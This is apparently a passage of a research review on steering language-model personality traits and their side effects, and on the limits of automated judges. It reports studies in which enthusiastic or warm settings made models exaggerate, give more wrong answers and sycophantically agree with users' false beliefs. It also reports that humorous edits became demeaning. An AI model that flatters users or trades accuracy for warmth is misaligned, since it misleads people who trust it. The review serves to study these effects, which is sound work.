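To compare the model's thesaurus with human expectations, the researchers recruited ten crowdworkers, using a screening test to exclude people who answered with AI. The workers judged, for example, whether it would be expected, unexpected or neither for a text to come back more disrespectful after they told someone to make it more professional. Labelling all 27,084 word pairs would have cost too much, so the workers labelled the 1,260 that the thesaurus marked as similar or dissimilar. Three workers judged each pair, and the researchers kept a label of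 "expected" or "unexpected" only if all three agreed.

A pair of words is suspicious if the words have similar effects in the model but people would not expect one to bring about the other. To test whether such pairs cause problems in practice, the researchers had the model produce new texts with and without one of the words, and GPT-4 chose which text showed more of the side effect, such as dishonesty. A baseline used pairs that people found unexpected, chosen without using the model's thesaurus. The table gives the share of pairs for which the side effect appeared at least 90 percent of the time in Llama 3 8B. In some tests, GPT-4 also replaced the crowdworkers.

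| Task | Source of expectations | Flagged pairs | Baseline pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing articles, memos and so on | Crowdworkers | 57% | 10% |
| Writing articles, memos and so on | GPT-4 | 40% | 7% |
| Editing its own answers | Crowdworkers | 57% | 7% |
| Editing its own answers | GPT-4 | 23% | 0% |

The paper's introduction attributes the 23 percent and zero figures to writing tasks, which it calls inference steering, but its detailed results list them under editing. Either way, the gradients predict side effects well. In the writing tasks with human labels, flagged pairs succeeded 80 percent of the time on average, compared with 48 percent for baseline pairs, which is close to chance for a judge picking one of two texts.

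Asking Llama 3 8B for an "enthusiastic" text made the text more dishonest 97 percent of the time, and asking for a "humorous" one made it more inaccurate every time. When the model edited its own answers to be humorous, they became more demeaning every time. These figures measure how often the text got worse, not by how much. One enthusiastic article claimed that the James Webb telescope had found water vapor on Mars, possibly a sign of life. Astronomers have known about that water vapor for decades, so the claim is more an exaggeration than an outright lie.

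The human labels also depend partly on the instructions. The researchers told workers to count a change as unexpected if it made the text worse, for instance by making it insulting. Without this instruction, some workers might have expected a humorous text to make fun of somebody.

The study's two models, Llama 3 8B (2024) and Mistral 7B (2023), are small and far behind current chatbots, so their exact failure rates are weak evidence about what people use now. But a newer model may also respond unevenly to trait words. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, told GPT-5.2 to be high in one of the Big Five traits while it chatted, sold electronics or shopped for them. In English dialogues, the role explained about 42 percent of the variance in how open the model seemed, while the instruction to be open explained 25 percent.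 For neuroticism, the instruction explained 93 percent. As a salesperson, the model had much the same overall profile whichever trait the researchers requested, except neuroticism, so a shop that sets its chatbot to "curious" may see little difference.

### What users notice in an altered chatbot

Another model scored the GPT-5.2 dialogues, as in most studies of this kind. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) instead used human ratings in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They trained a direction in Llama 3.1 70B that makes replies more or less "relationship-seeking", which covers warmth, humor, simulated emotion and interest in the user. In a preliminary study, 297 British adults read and held conversations at different steering strengths, then rated them on scales between opposites such as cold and warm, impersonal and personal,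 or tool and friend.

The rating method is close to a semantic differential. The average of six such ratings rose steadily with steering strength, while ratings of clarity, coherence and grammar showed no significant trend, so people perceived the intended change. But the average can't show whether the model became warmer or mainly more humanlike, and none of the scales measured honesty.

In the main experiment, 2,028 British adults were asked to talk to one version of the model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers compared versions steered toward relationship-seeking with those steered away from it, on scales from 0 to 100. Users saw the relationship-seeking versions as more of a friend and less of a tool (by 14.5 points) and felt better understood by them (10.3 points). AI also seemed more conscious to these users afterward (11.0 points). But they did not find the relationship-seeking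 versions more helpful (0.2 points). So users judged friendliness separately from usefulness, much as people separate warmth from competence.

Participants were less accurate about other things. Even those whose model had no memory of earlier conversations rated its memory 13.2 points higher when it was friendlier. The steering also made the model more sycophantic. On standard tests, its sycophancy score rose from 36.9 percent at the coldest setting to 88.6 percent at the warmest, although both settings were more extreme than any in the four-week experiment. The helpfulness ratings contain no evidence that users noticed the increase in sycophancy.

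Users liked the model most when the trait was steered at moderate strength, and less at the highest strength. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) found a similar pattern with prompts instead of steering. In that study, 150 American adults planned a day in New York with a GPT-4o assistant whose prompt set all of the Big Five traits (with emotional stability in place of neuroticism) to low, medium or high. The medium version scored higher than the low one on all six measures, including trust and enjoyment, and higher than the high one on likeability and intelligence.

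Participants noticed that something had changed. One called the low version "a little flat", and another compared the high version to a teenage cheerleader. But the researchers didn't ask users to rate the assistant's five traits, so it isn't clear that they perceived conscientiousness or openness specifically. Because all five traits moved together, it's also unclear which of them put people off. The high version was meant to be more conscientious and more open than the low one, but the two had the same median intelligence rating.

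Strong settings may produce caricatures. In the smaller of the two open models in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, the five traits that responded most to steering included being hyperbolic, impolite and rigid about protocol. Steering toward some other traits failed to raise them and often lowered them.

### What a model says about itself and what it decides

Rahman and Desai gave the assistant personality questionnaires to check whether their prompts worked. Its scores fell in the intended range 92 percent of the time across all combinations of low, medium and high trait levels. This result is reassuring only if the model behaves the way it describes itself.

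*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models' answers to a Big Five questionnaire with the decisions they then made in 11 short scenarios. Each scenario was aimed at one narrow part of a trait, such as sociability or trust. The model gave a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to allocate, and explained its choice in about 50 words. GPT-5.4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for the trait.

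The researchers first tested the scenarios on people. They kept a scenario only if people's decisions correlated with their own questionnaire answers, and rewrote those that failed, over three rounds. The final correlations ranged from 0.21 for trust to 0.54 for productiveness. These are moderate at best, and probably somewhat inflated because the researchers selected scenarios that showed a correlation. People don't act quite as they describe themselves either, so a fair test of models needs a human baseline.

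Yang and colleagues measured the gap by subtracting the decision score from the questionnaire score for each of the Big Five, squaring the differences and averaging them. The square root converts this back into points on the five-point scale:

| | Average squared gap | Typical difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.445 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.189 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.234 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.849 | 0.92 |
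| Qwen3 235B (thinking) | 1.541 | 1.24 |

The smallest model looks more consistent than people only because its scores for descriptions and decisions both stay near the middle of the scale. A model that answered 3 to everything would have no gap between the two scores. The larger models give answers further from the middle, and their descriptions and decisions then differ. Size may not be the cause, because these models also differ in how they were trained to reason.

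When the researchers assigned models a personality, most expressed it more consistently in the questionnaire than in their decisions. A developer who checks a new personality setting with a questionnaire will therefore tend to overestimate its effect on the model's decisions. The gap narrowed in 12 of 13 models when, before each decision, the model had to state its traits and work out how someone with those traits would act.

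Part of the gap may come from the scenarios rather than the models. How a person chooses to spend a free evening can indicate how sociable they are, but the same choice may indicate nothing about a model, which has no free time. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume the scenarios also work for models. Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by measuring behavior they can count directly. *Persona Vectors in Games*, for instance, describes separate measures of how altruistic an answer sounds and how many dollars the model gives away.

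### Warmer models make more mistakes

The most useful measure for warmth and honesty is the number of false answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, and human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

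The warm models also made more mistakes. On questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the share of wrong answers rose by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a user who feels down asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is. The original model corrects the user, while the warm model sympathizes and agrees.

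The researchers tested several other explanations. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the increase only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Training three of the models on cold rewrites of the same replies left their accuracy about the same or improved it, so training alone did not explain the increase. Four of the five warm models did as well as before on tests of broad knowledge, and all five did on mathematics, so they had apparently not forgotten the facts. Simply instructing a model to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

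The intervention increased warmth, and people perceived the increase, but it also made the chatbot less reliable, which is the opposite of what the word "warmth" suggests. Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the impression of good intentions, which includes seeming trustworthy, and in the nine-language study "kind" and "honest" belonged to the same factor. Users who rely on that association will trust a warm chatbot more even as it becomes less reliable.

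The models may still have learned this from people. People often soften the truth to comfort a friend, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that conversations in the training text contain many examples of this. If so, the models reproduce how people behave when they are trying to be warm. Trait ratings don't record that behavior because they compare people with one another.

All five models date from 2024, and the training was simpler than what large developers use. The researchers don't claim that every way of making a model warm has this drawback. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies, but they haven't shown that this works.

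### Why automated judges are not enough

Most steering results rely on automated judges that score only the qualities researchers specify. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), for example, the judge gives each answer one score for the intended trait and one for coherence, so an answer steered toward humor could get full marks on both even if its joke is demeaning.

Adding more scores would help with that, but the judge may also misread a word the same way the model does. If both have learned from text that enthusiasm includes some exaggeration, the judge will reward exaggerated articles for being enthusiastic. Jones and colleagues give this as a reason to keep people involved.

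Judges agree well with the people researchers have compared them with. Jones and colleagues checked 200 comparisons and found that GPT-4 matched the majority of three crowdworkers 84 percent of the time, while individual workers matched that majority 91 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues found that 98.5 percent of their judge's scores were within one point of the median score from four human annotators. These checks support using judges in place of those particular raters, but they don't measure how people elsewhere would rate the same replies.

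Some arithmetic shows how little they imply. Suppose a judge's scores correlate at a with average ratings in one country, and those ratings correlate at b with average ratings in another. The judge's correlation with the second country must then lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Activity ratings correlated below 0.2 between many of the communities Heise compared. If a judge's ratings correlate at 0.9 with one country's, and the two countries' ratings correlate at 0.2, the judge's correlation with the second country could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.61. Communities agree more on evaluation, but even if the two countries' ratings correlate at 0.6, the range is 0.19 to 0.89.

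Yang and colleagues recalibrated their judge's scores to match the spread of human ones, so that a score at the judge's 80th percentile becomes roughly the human score at the 80th percentile. This corrects a judge that is too generous, but it can't help if people in another country would rank the replies differently, because it leaves the judge's ranking almost unchanged.

GPT-5.2's personality scores were broadly similar in English and Japanese dialogues, but the same judge scored both sets using English instructions. GPT-5.2 may behave alike in both languages, or the judge may have applied English standards to Japanese politeness. When a second judge rescored the English dialogues, the two judges' scores correlated at 0.90 on neuroticism but only 0.50 on agreeableness. Most of the dialogues were probably quite agreeable, which would lower the correlation but also make small differences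 between raters matter more. Nagao and colleagues note that agreement between judges does not establish how people would perceive the dialogues.

The experiments with human users don't fill this gap, because their participants were British or American and used English. Ratings from more countries need not be expensive. Jones and colleagues paid $144 for human ratings of 200 comparisons, and estimated that human ratings of all 24,000 would have cost over $17,000. Model judges could score the full set while people in ten countries rated the same 200 comparisons in their own languages. The human ratings would cost about $1,440 at the same rate, plus translation.
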